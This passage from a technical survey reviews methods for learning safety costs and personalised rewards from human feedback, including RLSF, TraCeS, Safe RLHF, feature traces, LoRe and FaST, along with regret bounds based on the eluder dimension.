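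| Driving (3 tasks) | 1 | 2,912 to 6,242 | up to about 620,000 |

One label per trajectory was enough only in the first group. A robot that leaves its permitted area tends to stay outside for a while, but it touches an obstacle for only a few steps out of 1,000. When Chirra and colleagues used longer segments in one of the obstacle tasks, the program overestimated the cost much more and performance dropped considerably.

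The choice of tasks weakens the case for combining an unrestricted cost function with long segments. In each of the seven tasks with whole-trajectory labels, the true cost depends on only position or only speed, so a simple cut-off could represent it. In the obstacle and driving tasks, the cost depends on several quantities at once, and those tasks needed a label for every step. A person could find one bad step among 1,024 with ten answers by judging half of the remaining steps each time, but RLSF uses segments of fixed length, so it doesn't search this way.

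Its costs are also limited to 0 and 1, so a step in which the car brushes a kerb gets the same cost as one in which it hits a pedestrian. The designer must know the threshold in advance. Chirra and colleagues say the method still needs testing with people, since all the labels came from a script.

Chirra and colleagues' transfer results are more encouraging. They learned a cost while training a simple robot called Point, then used it without further feedback to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control. Compared with training on the true cost, Doggo earned 74% of the return on a task with a boundary and broke the limit on 0.18% of steps rather than 0.63%. On a task with obstacles, it earned 83% of the return and its cost stayed below the threshold. Chirra and colleagues made this transfer possible by leaving the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost's inputs.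 Finn and colleagues' learned pouring cost, however, worked poorly when the robot reused it at new cup positions.

### Learning an unstated tolerance

RLSF's evaluator must mark a segment as unsafe if it contains a single bad moment, and a separate threshold sets how many bad moments are acceptable. People don't usually judge driving this way. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that briefly leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. How much of this is acceptable depends on the car's speed and the weather. Most people couldn't state a limit in advance, but they could still say whether a drive had stayed within acceptable bounds.

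In TraCeS, a neural network processes the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a short summary of the earlier steps. At each step it produces a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far is the probability that no violation has occurred yet. If the probability is 0.95 after 40 steps and the factor at step 41 is 0.4, the probability falls to 0.38. The cost of a step is minus the natural logarithm of its factor, so step 41 has a cost of 0.92, and a step with a factor of 1 has a cost of 0.

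The factor depends on the summary as well as the current step, so the same action can have different costs at different times. The first second outside the lane may have a cost near zero, and the tenth may have a high one. RLSF would assign both the same cost if the car's situation were otherwise identical.

TraCeS also multiplies many probabilities, but it trains on the labels directly, without RLSF's substitute loss. Low and colleagues keep training stable by adding the probabilities' logarithms and not letting any logarithm fall below −7. They also use labels at several checkpoints along a trajectory, so some of the products contain fewer probabilities.

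The designer chooses only what share of trajectories should be acceptable, usually 90%, and doesn't need to know a threshold. The program then keeps the average total cost at or below −log 0.9, which is about 0.105. This is stricter than the designer asked for. Suppose 95% of trajectories are certain to be acceptable and the rest each have only a 1% chance of being acceptable. The policy meets the 90% target, but its average cost is 0.05 × (−log 0.01), or about 0.23, so the program rejects it.

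TraCeS assumes that violations are irreversible. No factor can be greater than 1, so good behaviour later can't restore the probability. This assumption is right for a crash, or for a limit on the total time spent outside the lane. It would be wrong for a limit on average speed, because a driver who has gone too fast can slow down and still meet the limit.

### TraCeS on 12 tasks

Low and colleagues ran 12 simulated tasks in which the true limit was 25 unsafe steps, and averaged the results over eight runs of each.

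| Method | What the method knows | Tasks with an average of 25 unsafe steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard methods | Cost and threshold | 7 of 12 and 11 of 12 |
| RLSF | Threshold | 7 of 8 |
| Separate estimates of cost and threshold | Neither | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 |

In the method with separate estimates, adding the same amount to a trajectory's cost and to the threshold leaves every prediction unchanged. TraCeS avoids this problem by never estimating a threshold. Low and colleagues claim only that it learns a cost useful for controlling the robot, not that it recovers the true cost. In practice, the learned cost tended to peak around the step where the total passed 25.

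Low and colleagues ran TraCeS and RLSF on the same eight tasks, and TraCeS earned a higher return in six. In five of the eight, RLSF averaged fewer than six unsafe steps although 25 were allowed, as we would expect from a method that overestimates costs.

These results don't quite show what one label per trajectory can do, because TraCeS received a label every 5 or 20 steps in the main experiments. This may be less work than it sounds, since violations are irreversible and marking the first bad checkpoint therefore determines all the labels. When Low and colleagues gave only one label at the end of each of 5,000 trajectories, TraCeS stayed within the limit on two of the four tasks they tried. It was slightly over on the third, at 26.6, and averaged 50.8 on the fourth.

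With checkpoints, 1,000 labelled trajectories per task were enough to keep the cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, usually with a lower return. That number excludes the labelled trajectories on which Low and colleagues had already trained the network. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, the cost exceeded the limit on three of four tasks, and on one of those three it did so with only a twentieth flipped. Apart from a small study with a human annotator, all the labels came from a program with access to the true cost.

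### Selecting whole trajectories

A program with a large collection of recorded behaviour may not need to identify which steps were unsafe. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select probably safe trajectories from such a collection, then train a policy to imitate them.

The method first trains a network on comparisons of short clips. The comparisons constrain only the total score of a clip, so the scores of individual states remain partly arbitrary. If two states always appear together, the network can raise one state's score and lower the other's by the same amount without changing any prediction. Averaging over a whole trajectory cancels much of this arbitrariness, so the program ranks trajectories by their average score and keeps the best ones.

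The program then checks the selection with 200 labels, each recording whether a randomly chosen trajectory went over its safety budget. Suppose the program is set to keep the top 15%, and 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories are in that group. If four or fewer of the 30 went over budget, the program certifies that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe. If more than a quarter were unsafe, the selection would pass this test less than 10% of the time. If the test fails, the program reports the failure and uses a cautious selection without a certificate.

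The resulting policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks. Policies that imitated all the truly safe trajectories also stayed within budget on 12, but that method requires a label for every trajectory in the collection. Policies learned using a simple classifier trained on the 200 labels alone stayed within budget on 11. This is the best evidence that a few labels for whole trajectories can be enough, at least when the recordings contain plenty of safe behaviour to imitate.

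Shorter segments were worse here. Imitating every segment labelled safe kept only two of the 15 tasks within budget, even with complete labels. Giving more weight to individual safe actions also failed, with costs as high as 235 against a budget of 20, even though Haroon and Fleming supplied exact safety values. They explain that avoiding a hazard takes a series of actions, which reweighting breaks up. RLSF and TraCeS did well with costs for single steps, but their robots could discover such a series through practice.

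Despite the 12 successes, the program obtained a certificate on only four of the 15 tasks. The certificate covers the recordings selected for training, not the policy trained on them.

### Safety labels for language models

An answer from a language model is also a long stretch of behaviour, and people can judge it as a whole. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but a refusal is safer. With separate rankings, workers can record both judgements without weighing one against the other.

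The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The safety labels and harmlessness rankings train a separate cost model. For a pair in which answer A is the more harmful, its loss is

loss = −log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A · C(A)) − log σ(s_B · C(B))

Here C is the learned cost, s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry curve. The first term uses the ranking, and the other two use the labels. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero.

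The labels make zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers, which rankings alone can't do. Suppose A is harmful with a cost of 2 and B is a safe refusal with a cost of −1. If we add 3 to both costs, the ranking term stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.49 to 2.18 because B is safe and now has a positive cost. The program can therefore use zero as its threshold. The model gives each answer a single cost, so it doesn't have to identify the harmful sentence.

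Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost. Human evaluators found the language model Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) objects that limiting the average lets very safe answers compensate for harmful ones. If nine answers cost −1 each and one costs 8, the average is −0.1 and the model meets the limit.

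*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model itself, arguing that rankings outweigh the labels because four answers have only four labels but form six pairs. It also argues that ranking two harmless answers forces the model to give one of them a higher cost, and it shows two safe answers that Dai and colleagues' model scored as unsafe. The argument isn't fully convincing, because costs of −3 and −1 would rank two answers while marking both as safe. Dai and colleagues' formula also includes both answers' labels with every ranked pair, although repeating a label adds no new information. Two examples are weak evidence of how often the model makes this mistake.

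### Safety hidden in mixed preferences

Companies often have plenty of ordinary preference data but few safety labels. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to learn safety from comparisons made by people who have different goals but all want to avoid the same dangers. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty for every unsafe step.

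If the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on enough comparisons will rank them the same way. For trajectories of 100 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1, the proof requires a penalty of more than 200 per unsafe step, because one unsafe step must outweigh everything else that a person likes about the trajectory.

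The single model also learns preferences unrelated to safety, which causes trouble when a robot has a new task. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does. If most people wanted the robot to move slowly, adding the learned reward to a task that requires speed would slow the robot down.

The program therefore learns a set of skills from the comparisons, each fitting one kind of preference, and a second policy learns to switch between the skills to earn the new task's reward. Every skill should avoid the shared dangers, so combinations of them should too. In six simulated environments, two versions of this method reduced unsafe behaviour to 2% and 3% of the level seen when the robot pursued only the task, and earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method that knew the true safety penalty.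 Adding the single learned reward to the task's reward with equal weight gave 82% of the reward and 5% of the unsafe behaviour. Giving one group ten times as much data as each of the others barely affected the skills but made the combined reward perform worse.

The same experiments support asking about safety separately. A reward model trained on comparisons about safety alone cut unsafe behaviour to 1%, with no loss of reward on average. In a toy language task where the program picks one of two answers, the skills eliminated harmful choices, but the task score fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

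A program generated the preferences in these tests from a shared safety rule. Real groups may not share one. Two of the ten people in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study, for example, tolerated some collisions.

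## The case for learning the features first and the weights second

People who want different things from a car, a robot or a written answer often notice the same properties but weigh them differently. In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study, for example, people disagreed about how bad a collision is, though they presumably agreed on what counts as one. A program could therefore learn the properties once, using a neural network and as many labels as that takes, and then learn only a handful of weights for each person or task.

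The final cost is again a weighted sum, this time of learned features, so a new person has to answer only a few questions and nobody has to write the features by hand. However, ordinary feedback mixes features and weights. If someone steers around a cyclist, the program has to work out both that cyclists matter and how much. Supporters therefore look for labels that separate the two. One person can teach a feature directly, or a program can look for the features behind many people's disagreements.

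### Teaching a feature by moving a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its path goes over a laptop. The robot's features record the height of the cup and whether it is upright, but nothing about laptops. If the owner demonstrates a path around the laptop, a neural network might learn to avoid laptops, but it might instead learn to prefer curved paths.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the owner teach the missing feature on its own. The owner places the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and guides it to where the feature is weakest, a comfortable distance away. This recorded movement is a feature trace. The owner doesn't assign any numbers and only has to make sure the feature keeps decreasing along the way.

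Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 20 states therefore contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ordered pairs, and ten such traces contain 1,900. A neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula, with the feature values of two states in place of the rewards of two trajectories, gives the probability P(s over s′) that s has the higher value. Training minimises

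loss = −Σ log P(s over s′) − λ Σ [log P(s over s′) + log P(s′ over s)]

The first sum runs over the ordered pairs, where s is the earlier state, and works like Christiano and colleagues' loss for comparisons. The second sum runs over pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces, so ten traces give 90 more pairs. This sum is smallest when the two values in each pair are equal, and λ sets how much it counts. Without the second sum, the network's values could fall from 10 to 8 along one trace and from 3 to 1 along another, although both traces began above the laptop.

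The 1,900 pairs contain less information than 1,900 separate comparisons would, because the 19 pairs of neighbouring states in each trace imply all the other pairs in that trace. Ten traces are therefore worth about 190 comparisons, which is still a lot for ten movements of an arm.

The robot also has to detect when a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues use β, the reliability term in the formula for reward-rational choice, to measure how well the robot's features account for what the person does. When the owner pushes the arm, the robot computes the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the owner pushed much harder than that, the push was probably about something other than those features, so the estimate of β is low and the robot asks for feature traces. This partly answers the objection that nobody may realise a weighted sum lacks a feature,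 although a clumsy push can also produce a low estimate.

### Traces compared with demonstrations

A longer study by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, compared learning features from traces with training a neural network to learn the whole reward from demonstrations, much as Finn and colleagues did. In each of three tasks, a real robot arm had two features and lacked a third, such as the distance to a laptop or a person. An expert provided up to ten recordings for each method, and the demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces.

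The reward learned from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data. Its error fell as the number of traces grew, while the other network's error didn't fall consistently. However, the true reward in each task was an equally weighted sum of two features, so the method that assumed a weighted sum started with the correct form.

The researchers also had to know which kind of measurement mattered for each feature. When the network received both the positions and the orientations of objects, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained each feature on positions only or orientations only.

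Twelve novices with technical backgrounds then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. They gave ten traces for each feature, and their features were much closer in accuracy to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. When the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from novice traces led to a better reward than training a network on expert demonstrations with the real arm. But when the robot had to build its whole reward from three novice features, the traces had no reliable advantage over demonstrations. Expert traces had done better than demonstrations on rewards that combined two or three features.

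The mouse may partly explain this, as several participants found it frustrating. A more serious limitation is that Bobu and colleagues told everyone which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can identify which features their robot is missing. They also expect abstract features such as comfort, and features that change abruptly, to be hard to teach this way.

### One extra feature from ordinary comparisons

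A person who can't say which feature a reward is missing can still choose between two trajectories. Katz and colleagues therefore learned an extra feature from comparisons alone. Their reward for a simulated car was a weighted sum of four hand-written features and the output of a small neural network. They first used comparisons to estimate the weights of the hand-written features, then trained the network and adjusted all five weights.

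The comparisons had to look like plausible driving. The usual rule for picking the most informative question once produced a choice between a car that repeatedly hit another car and a car that left the road and reversed. People's answers to such questions reveal little about their driving style. Katz and colleagues instead showed pairs of trajectories that were each the best possible for some plausible set of weights.

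Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, 70 for training the network and 30 for checking it. On 75 new comparisons, the extra feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 people. The exception was the person whose choices the four hand-written features already predicted best.

The network had about 600 parameters and only 70 answers to learn from. It probably worked because the hand-written features already captured most of the drivers' preferences, and because the researchers trained each network 40 times and kept the five versions that did best on the 30 validation answers. For one driver, the new feature was high only when the car pointed almost straight along the road, while the hand-written heading feature fell off gradually. So the network seems to have refined an existing feature more than it discovered a new one. It couldn't have discovered much, because its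 only inputs were the car's lane position, heading, speed and distance from the other car.

Each driver's extra feature was also personal, so the next driver has to answer another 100 questions.

### Shared features and personal weights

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a language model that always gives the first answer always disappoints the 49%. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this example to argue for a reward that differs between people. Training a separate network for each person would take far too many labels, so they divide the reward into a shared part and a personal part:

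r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, φ lists the answer's features, and w_h lists person h's weights. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls this structure the standard model in personalisation research.

First, a group of raters compares answers, and the program records which rater gave each label. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the features and all the raters' weights together. If one rater consistently prefers short answers and another prefers long ones, the network can fit both by learning length as a feature, without anyone having to name it, and giving it opposite weights for the two raters.

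For a new person, the program freezes the features and fits only that person's weights, using the same formula. This fitting step is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In the experiments, the shared network had about 2 billion parameters, while each person usually had 32 weights.

### Why the number of raters matters

The features have to suit people who never gave any labels, so Barreto and colleagues study how far a model's average error on the raters' answers can differ from its error on the whole population. For a model fixed in advance, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most

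(1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (V_within / n + V_between))]

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of answers from each, and g is ln(2/δ). V_within measures how much the error varies between one person's answers, and V_between measures how much the average error varies between people.

Collecting more answers from the same raters shrinks only the V_within term. Suppose errors range from 0 to 1, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01, and δ is 5%.

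| Raters | Answers from each | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.156 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.050 |

Even unlimited answers from 20 people would barely lower the upper limit on the error, while spreading the original 200 answers over 200 people would cut it by two thirds. With only 20 people, the limit can't fall below a certain value, because those people may not represent everyone else however well we know them. This doesn't prove that the error itself has a minimum above zero.

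For a fixed total number of answers, the formula gives the best result when each rater gives only one. That would be poor training data for this model, because almost any weights agree with a single answer, so the program couldn't tell raters' tastes apart. Barreto and colleagues' second bound, which covers choosing a model from a class, also contains a term that grows with the size of the class. If all raters agree, modelling their tastes separately only makes the class larger and may increase the number of labels needed.

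### Thirty answers from a new person

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with different tastes in writing. They chose 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its share of adverbs, and each simulated person either liked or disliked each one, giving 8,192 possible combinations of tastes. Sixty of these people labelled the training data. The program, which was never given the list of properties, then had to predict the choices of 500 others.

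With one answer from a new person, the model correctly predicted 54.8% of that person's other choices. Five answers raised this to 58.9%, ten to 70.5% and thirty to 76.6%, but ninety reached only 79.0%. Most of this accuracy comes from the features. When the researchers instead trained a single reward for everyone and then refitted its last layer to ten answers from each new person, the refitted version did no better than the single reward, evidently because features learned from pooled answers capture little about how people differ.

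They also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a person's answers, and neither model predicted that person's choices better than chance. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The simulated people had rewards that were weighted sums of shared properties, so these tests favour the method. In a harder test, eight or ten published reward models stood in for people, and the program had to adapt to one it had not trained on. It matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Those reward models reflect the averaged preferences of real people, and individuals probably disagree with each other more than the averages do.

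### LoRe, reward factorisation and FaST

Two other teams proposed the same structure at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model that turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and learns a small set of base rewards, each a weighted sum of those numbers. A person's weights on the base rewards can't be negative and must add up to one, so representing someone who dislikes what one base reward scores highly requires another that scores it low.

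*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) chooses each question according to how uncertain its estimate of the person's weights is. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use earlier raters. GPT-4o reads a questionnaire with several possible answers to each question and lists 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour. A smaller language model then scores every answer on each feature, and the program learns a person's weights from the answers they pick.

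| Method and test | Shared features | Answers from each new person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model, simulated tastes in writing | 32 | 30 | Predicts 76.6% of choices between two |
| LoRe, conversations with chatbots | 2 to 50 | About 4 | Predicts 71.0% of choices between two |
| LoRe, summaries of Reddit posts | 2 to 50 | 50 | Predicts 66.7% of choices between two |
| Reward factorisation, chatbot answers with simulated labels | Little gain beyond 6 | 10 | Personalised answers beat standard ones 80.2% of the time |
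| FaST, styles of explanation | 20 | 50 | Predicts 75.3% of choices among four |
| FaST, characters in a fantasy game | 20 | 64 | Predicts 69.4% of choices among three |

We can't rank the methods by the last column, because the tasks and measures differ. Only the two LoRe tests in the table used labels from real people. The chatbot conversations come from PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. With about four answers from each new person, LoRe was ten percentage points more accurate than a single shared reward. This is surprising, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16 types of people. Perhaps a few broad types explain much of the disagreement.

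LoRe's gain over the single reward was smaller on Reddit summaries, and it shrank as the single reward got more data. LoRe led by 6.2 points when 20 earlier workers had given 100 answers each. With 150 answers each, the lead fell to 2.4 points, mostly because the single reward had improved.

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each chose between two answers 15 times to train the weights and another 15 times to test them. They preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The features came entirely from simulated people who wanted things like longer or more formal answers, so features can transfer from simulated raters to real ones, at least for style.

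In the tests of FaST, GPT-4o both listed the features and simulated the people whose choices the program had to predict, so the features may match these simulated people better than they would match real ones. Still, using features helped when answers were scarce. On the fantasy characters, a neural network that learned a whole reward from the same 64 answers predicted 63.9% of choices correctly, 5.5 percentage points below FaST.

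Comparisons with rival methods vary considerably between studies. In one rival, variational preference learning, one network compresses a person's answers into a code and another uses that code to predict rewards. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues found it did worse for new people than a single shared reward. Shenfeld and colleagues found it about as good as their own method after five answers, but worse after ten. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which also tested LoRe and reward factorisation, found variational preference learning the strongest of this family. It seems too early to say which way of sharing information between people is best.

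### Labels from earlier people

One objection to this approach is that it moves the labelling to earlier raters without removing it. Barreto and colleagues' program needed only 30 answers from each new person, but it had already trained on about 192,000 answers from 60 simulated raters. That is 3,200 answers per rater, which few real people would give.

The earlier labels only have to be collected once, however many people use the system. Spread over 1,000 users, 192,000 answers come to 192 each, which isn't worthwhile if a user could train a simple reward with 100. Spread over a million users, they come to about one answer for every five people. The approach therefore suits a chatbot or a widely sold car much better than a single robot in a factory. Shenfeld and colleagues report that a separate model for each person needed 25 times as many of that person's answers to do as well.

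The earlier labels also have to suit the method. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, which most existing collections, including PRISM, don't provide, so they used a language model to simulate the users' missing judgments. LoRe could use PRISM unchanged, with only about 2,500 answers from earlier users, but it started from a reward model already trained on other people's preferences.

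FaST needs no data from earlier raters because it relies on what a language model already knows, so it depends on pretraining, as the large reward networks do. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* also needs no comparisons from the new person. Its program reads the person's past reviews instead, and on three datasets it matched variational preference learning in how closely its text resembled the person's own. This could save a lot of effort for people who have written many reviews, but the owner of a new robot arm has usually written nothing about where the arm should go.

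### A concern that no feature records

A harder objection is that the shared features, like a hand-written list, may omit something a new person cares about. Suppose a passenger has a back injury and cares mainly about speed bumps. If none of the raters minded bumps, nothing in their feedback would have led the program to learn a feature for bumps. It may even wrongly infer that the passenger dislikes narrow streets, if those have more bumps.

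Rare concerns are easy to miss. If 1% of people care about something, a group of 60 raters has a 55% chance of including none of them. With 500 raters the chance is below 1%, but the group may still include too few of these people for the network to learn the feature.

Barreto and colleagues tested what happens when raters and users differ. Both their model and a single shared reward became less accurate, but the shared reward's accuracy fell much more. This is only mildly reassuring, because all the simulated people cared about the same 13 properties and the groups differed only in how often their members liked those properties.

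Estimates of uncertainty don't reveal the problem either. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers a range of plausible weights from a person's comparisons. In simulation, ranges meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so about 89% of the time, even after only ten comparisons. But the simulated people made their choices according to the same model the program used. For the passenger with the bad back, the program could produce narrow ranges for the weights on the wrong features.

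One defence is to assume a person wants what most people want until there is evidence against it. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and penalises large deviations, so someone who has given few answers gets roughly the average person's weights. This limits the damage from a bad guess, but it doesn't help the program represent speed bumps.

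FaST reports a more hopeful result for Grog, a fantasy half-orc barbarian who likes direct and aggressive action. GPT-4o had written mostly tactful options, and when another language model rated how well actions suited Grog, the best available options averaged 2.87 out of 5. The program learned Grog's weights from these unsatisfactory options and used them to train a model that wrote new actions, which scored 3.30. Personal weights can therefore lead to behaviour that nobody offered the person, but only because some of the 20 features already captured what Grog wanted.

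A better remedy is to keep the list of features open. A robot that detects actions its features can't explain could ask for feature traces, as Bobu and colleagues propose, and then make the new feature available to everyone. Barreto and colleagues point out that hand-written features for agreed standards such as safety are also easy to add to their model. None of these studies combined features learned from a crowd with features taught by one person, so we don't know how well the two work together.

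A car maker may be happy for passengers to set personal weights for a smooth ride, but not for collisions. If collisions have their own feature, the maker can fix its weight for everyone. Learning features from a crowd doesn't guarantee such a separate feature. Shenfeld and colleagues note that a program can mix its features and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction, so the penalty for collisions may be spread over several features that also affect comfort and speed.

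## How the number of labels grows with the function class

Counting candidates, as in the earlier example of three weights and a table of 4,000 cells, works only when the class is finite and the answers contain no errors. For infinite classes, and for people who make mistakes, theorists have proved limits on how much a program can lose while it learns, which depend on two measures of the function class.

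### Regret, covering numbers and the eluder dimension

Suppose a program shows a person T pairs of overtakes and learns only which one the person prefers in each pair. For each pair, its regret grows by the difference between the best overtake's reward and the average reward of the two shown. If the best overtake has a reward of 5 and the two shown have rewards of 4 and 2, the regret grows by 2. If the total regret after T comparisons is 10√T, the average regret per comparison is 10/√T, which is 1 after 100 comparisons and 0.1 after 10,000.

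The covering number N of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them. It replaces a count of the functions when the class is infinite. If each of ten weights needs to be known only to one part in a hundred, N is about 100¹⁰. The theorems use the natural logarithm of N, which is about 46 in this example.

Learning can be slow even when the covering number is small. Suppose one option out of 10,000 is good and the rest are worthless. There are 10,000 candidate functions, one for each option, and the logarithm of 10,000 is only about 9. But a program that tries one option at a time may have to try nearly all of them to find the good one. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives a similar example, in which even the VC dimension, the measure behind SABRE's guarantee, is only 1.

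The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, does capture this difficulty. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, describe it as the number of mistakes a program has to make, in the worst case, to identify an unknown function. Formally, a situation x is ε-independent of the situations x₁ to xₙ if the class contains two functions f and g with

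√(Σ (f(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ))²) ≤ ε and |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ ε

The two functions almost agree on everything labelled so far but disagree about x, so the existing labels don't determine the value at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every situation is independent of all the earlier ones, for some fixed tolerance of at least ε.

### Ten features and a table of 10,000 states

Two cost tables over the same 10,000 states can agree on 9,999 labelled states and differ on the last one. Labels on the other states therefore don't determine a state's cost, so the eluder dimension is 10,000.

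If the cost is a weighted sum of ten features, exact labels for ten suitably different states determine the ten weights, and the weights determine the cost everywhere else. The eluder dimension is therefore about 10, though slightly higher because small errors can grow. If we know the cost of being 1 metre off centre to within ε, the cost at 2 metres may be wrong by 2ε, and the cost at 4 metres by 4ε. Since a feature can double only a few times before it reaches the end of its range, this growth adds a logarithmic factor.

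Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, proved a bound for any class with a finite eluder dimension d. They measure regret by how much more than half the time a person would prefer the best behaviour to the behaviours shown. Leaving out constants, smaller logarithms and a separate term for learning how the environment works, the regret is at most

√(d · log N · T)

With ten features, d is 10 and log N is about 46, so the bound is about 21√T if the preference probabilities are themselves weighted sums. With the table, and 100 possible values per state, d and log N are both a thousand times larger and the bound is about 21,000√T. Reaching an average loss of 0.1 takes about 46,000 comparisons with the features and 46 billion with the table.

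The second figure is far higher than the number of labels a table needs. A program could have people compare each state with one fixed reference state. About 400 answers per state, or 4 million in total, would estimate all 10,000 preference probabilities to within roughly 0.1. This is still almost 90 times the figure for the ten features. For weighted sums, the general bound is much closer to the number of labels needed, since Chen and colleagues also proved that no method can substantially improve on how it scales with the number of features or comparisons.

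### Rates for the other classes

Many research groups have contributed results for the classes in between. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lists the main results, all of which assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model or something similar.

| Class | Regret after T comparisons, without logarithms | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
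| Weighted sum | κd√T | d is the number of features |
| Smooth function with a known kernel | κ²γ√T | γ is the most that T comparisons can reveal about the function |
| Very wide neural network | κd̃√T | d̃ is an effective number of features |

The constant κ depends on the range of the rewards. A later method for smooth functions removed it. No method for weighted sums can improve on d√T.

The result for neural networks applies only to networks so wide that training hardly changes their internal features, which makes them behave much like a smooth function with a fixed kernel. It therefore doesn't cover the main attraction of ordinary networks, which is that they form new features during training.

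The general bound doesn't help much with ordinary networks either. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) shows that the dimension grows exponentially with the number of inputs even for a single ReLU, the simplest common network unit. A ReLU outputs zero on one side of a boundary and rises steadily on the other, so the boundary can be placed to make the output zero everywhere except in one small corner of the input space. In the worst case, a program has to check every corner, and the number of corners grows exponentially as inputs are added. Yet Christiano and colleagues trained useful reward networks with 700 answers per task, so the worst case is a poor guide to how many answers these networks usually need.

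### Why near-certain answers say little

Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a person comparing two overtakes is equally likely to pick either if their rewards are equal, and picks the better one 73% of the time if their rewards differ by 1. A few dozen answers are usually enough to tell these cases apart. If the rewards differ by 9, the person picks the worse overtake about once in 8,100 comparisons, and if they differ by 10, about once in 22,000. Telling those two cases apart takes tens of thousands of answers, because the probability of picking the better overtake is almost the same in both.

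The constant κ is 1 divided by the slope of the curve at its flattest relevant point. When rewards range from −5 to 5, the largest possible difference is 10 and κ is about 22,028. If the range doubles, κ rises to about 485 million. Long trajectories also make κ large. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives the formula κ = 2 + e^H + e^−H for trajectories of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so κ is about 3.3 million for trajectories of 15 steps.

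In the table above, κ multiplies the whole bound for weighted sums. It also affects Chen and colleagues' general bound, because their estimate of the eluder dimension for Bradley–Terry answers grows with κ². Taken literally, these bounds would mean that comparisons are thousands of times less efficient than numerical rewards.

### Choosing both options together

Ben Yahmed and colleagues showed in September 2026 that this penalty mostly disappears if the program chooses its comparisons well. As the program learns, it increasingly compares options that are both close to the best. Their rewards are then almost equal, which puts them near the steepest point of the Bradley–Terry curve, where the difference is zero and the slope is 1/4. A good program soon stops showing very unequal pairs, which give little information.

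Their algorithm, GINOP, finds the reward function f̂ in the class that best fits the answers so far. It also keeps every other function that fits nearly as well. For each pair of options x and x′, it computes ω(x, x′), the most that any two of the remaining functions disagree about the difference in reward between x and x′. It then shows the pair with the highest value of

f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′)

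Suppose the estimated rewards of overtakes A, B and C are 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0. The functions differ by up to 0.3 on A against B, 1.6 on A against C and 1.5 on B against C. Adding each pair's estimated rewards to its difference gives scores of 4.1, 4.6 and 4.3, so the person compares A with C. If the answers reduce the difference on A against C to 0.4, that pair's score falls to 3.4, below the 4.1 for A against B. Many earlier algorithms choose the apparent winner first and then look for a challenger.

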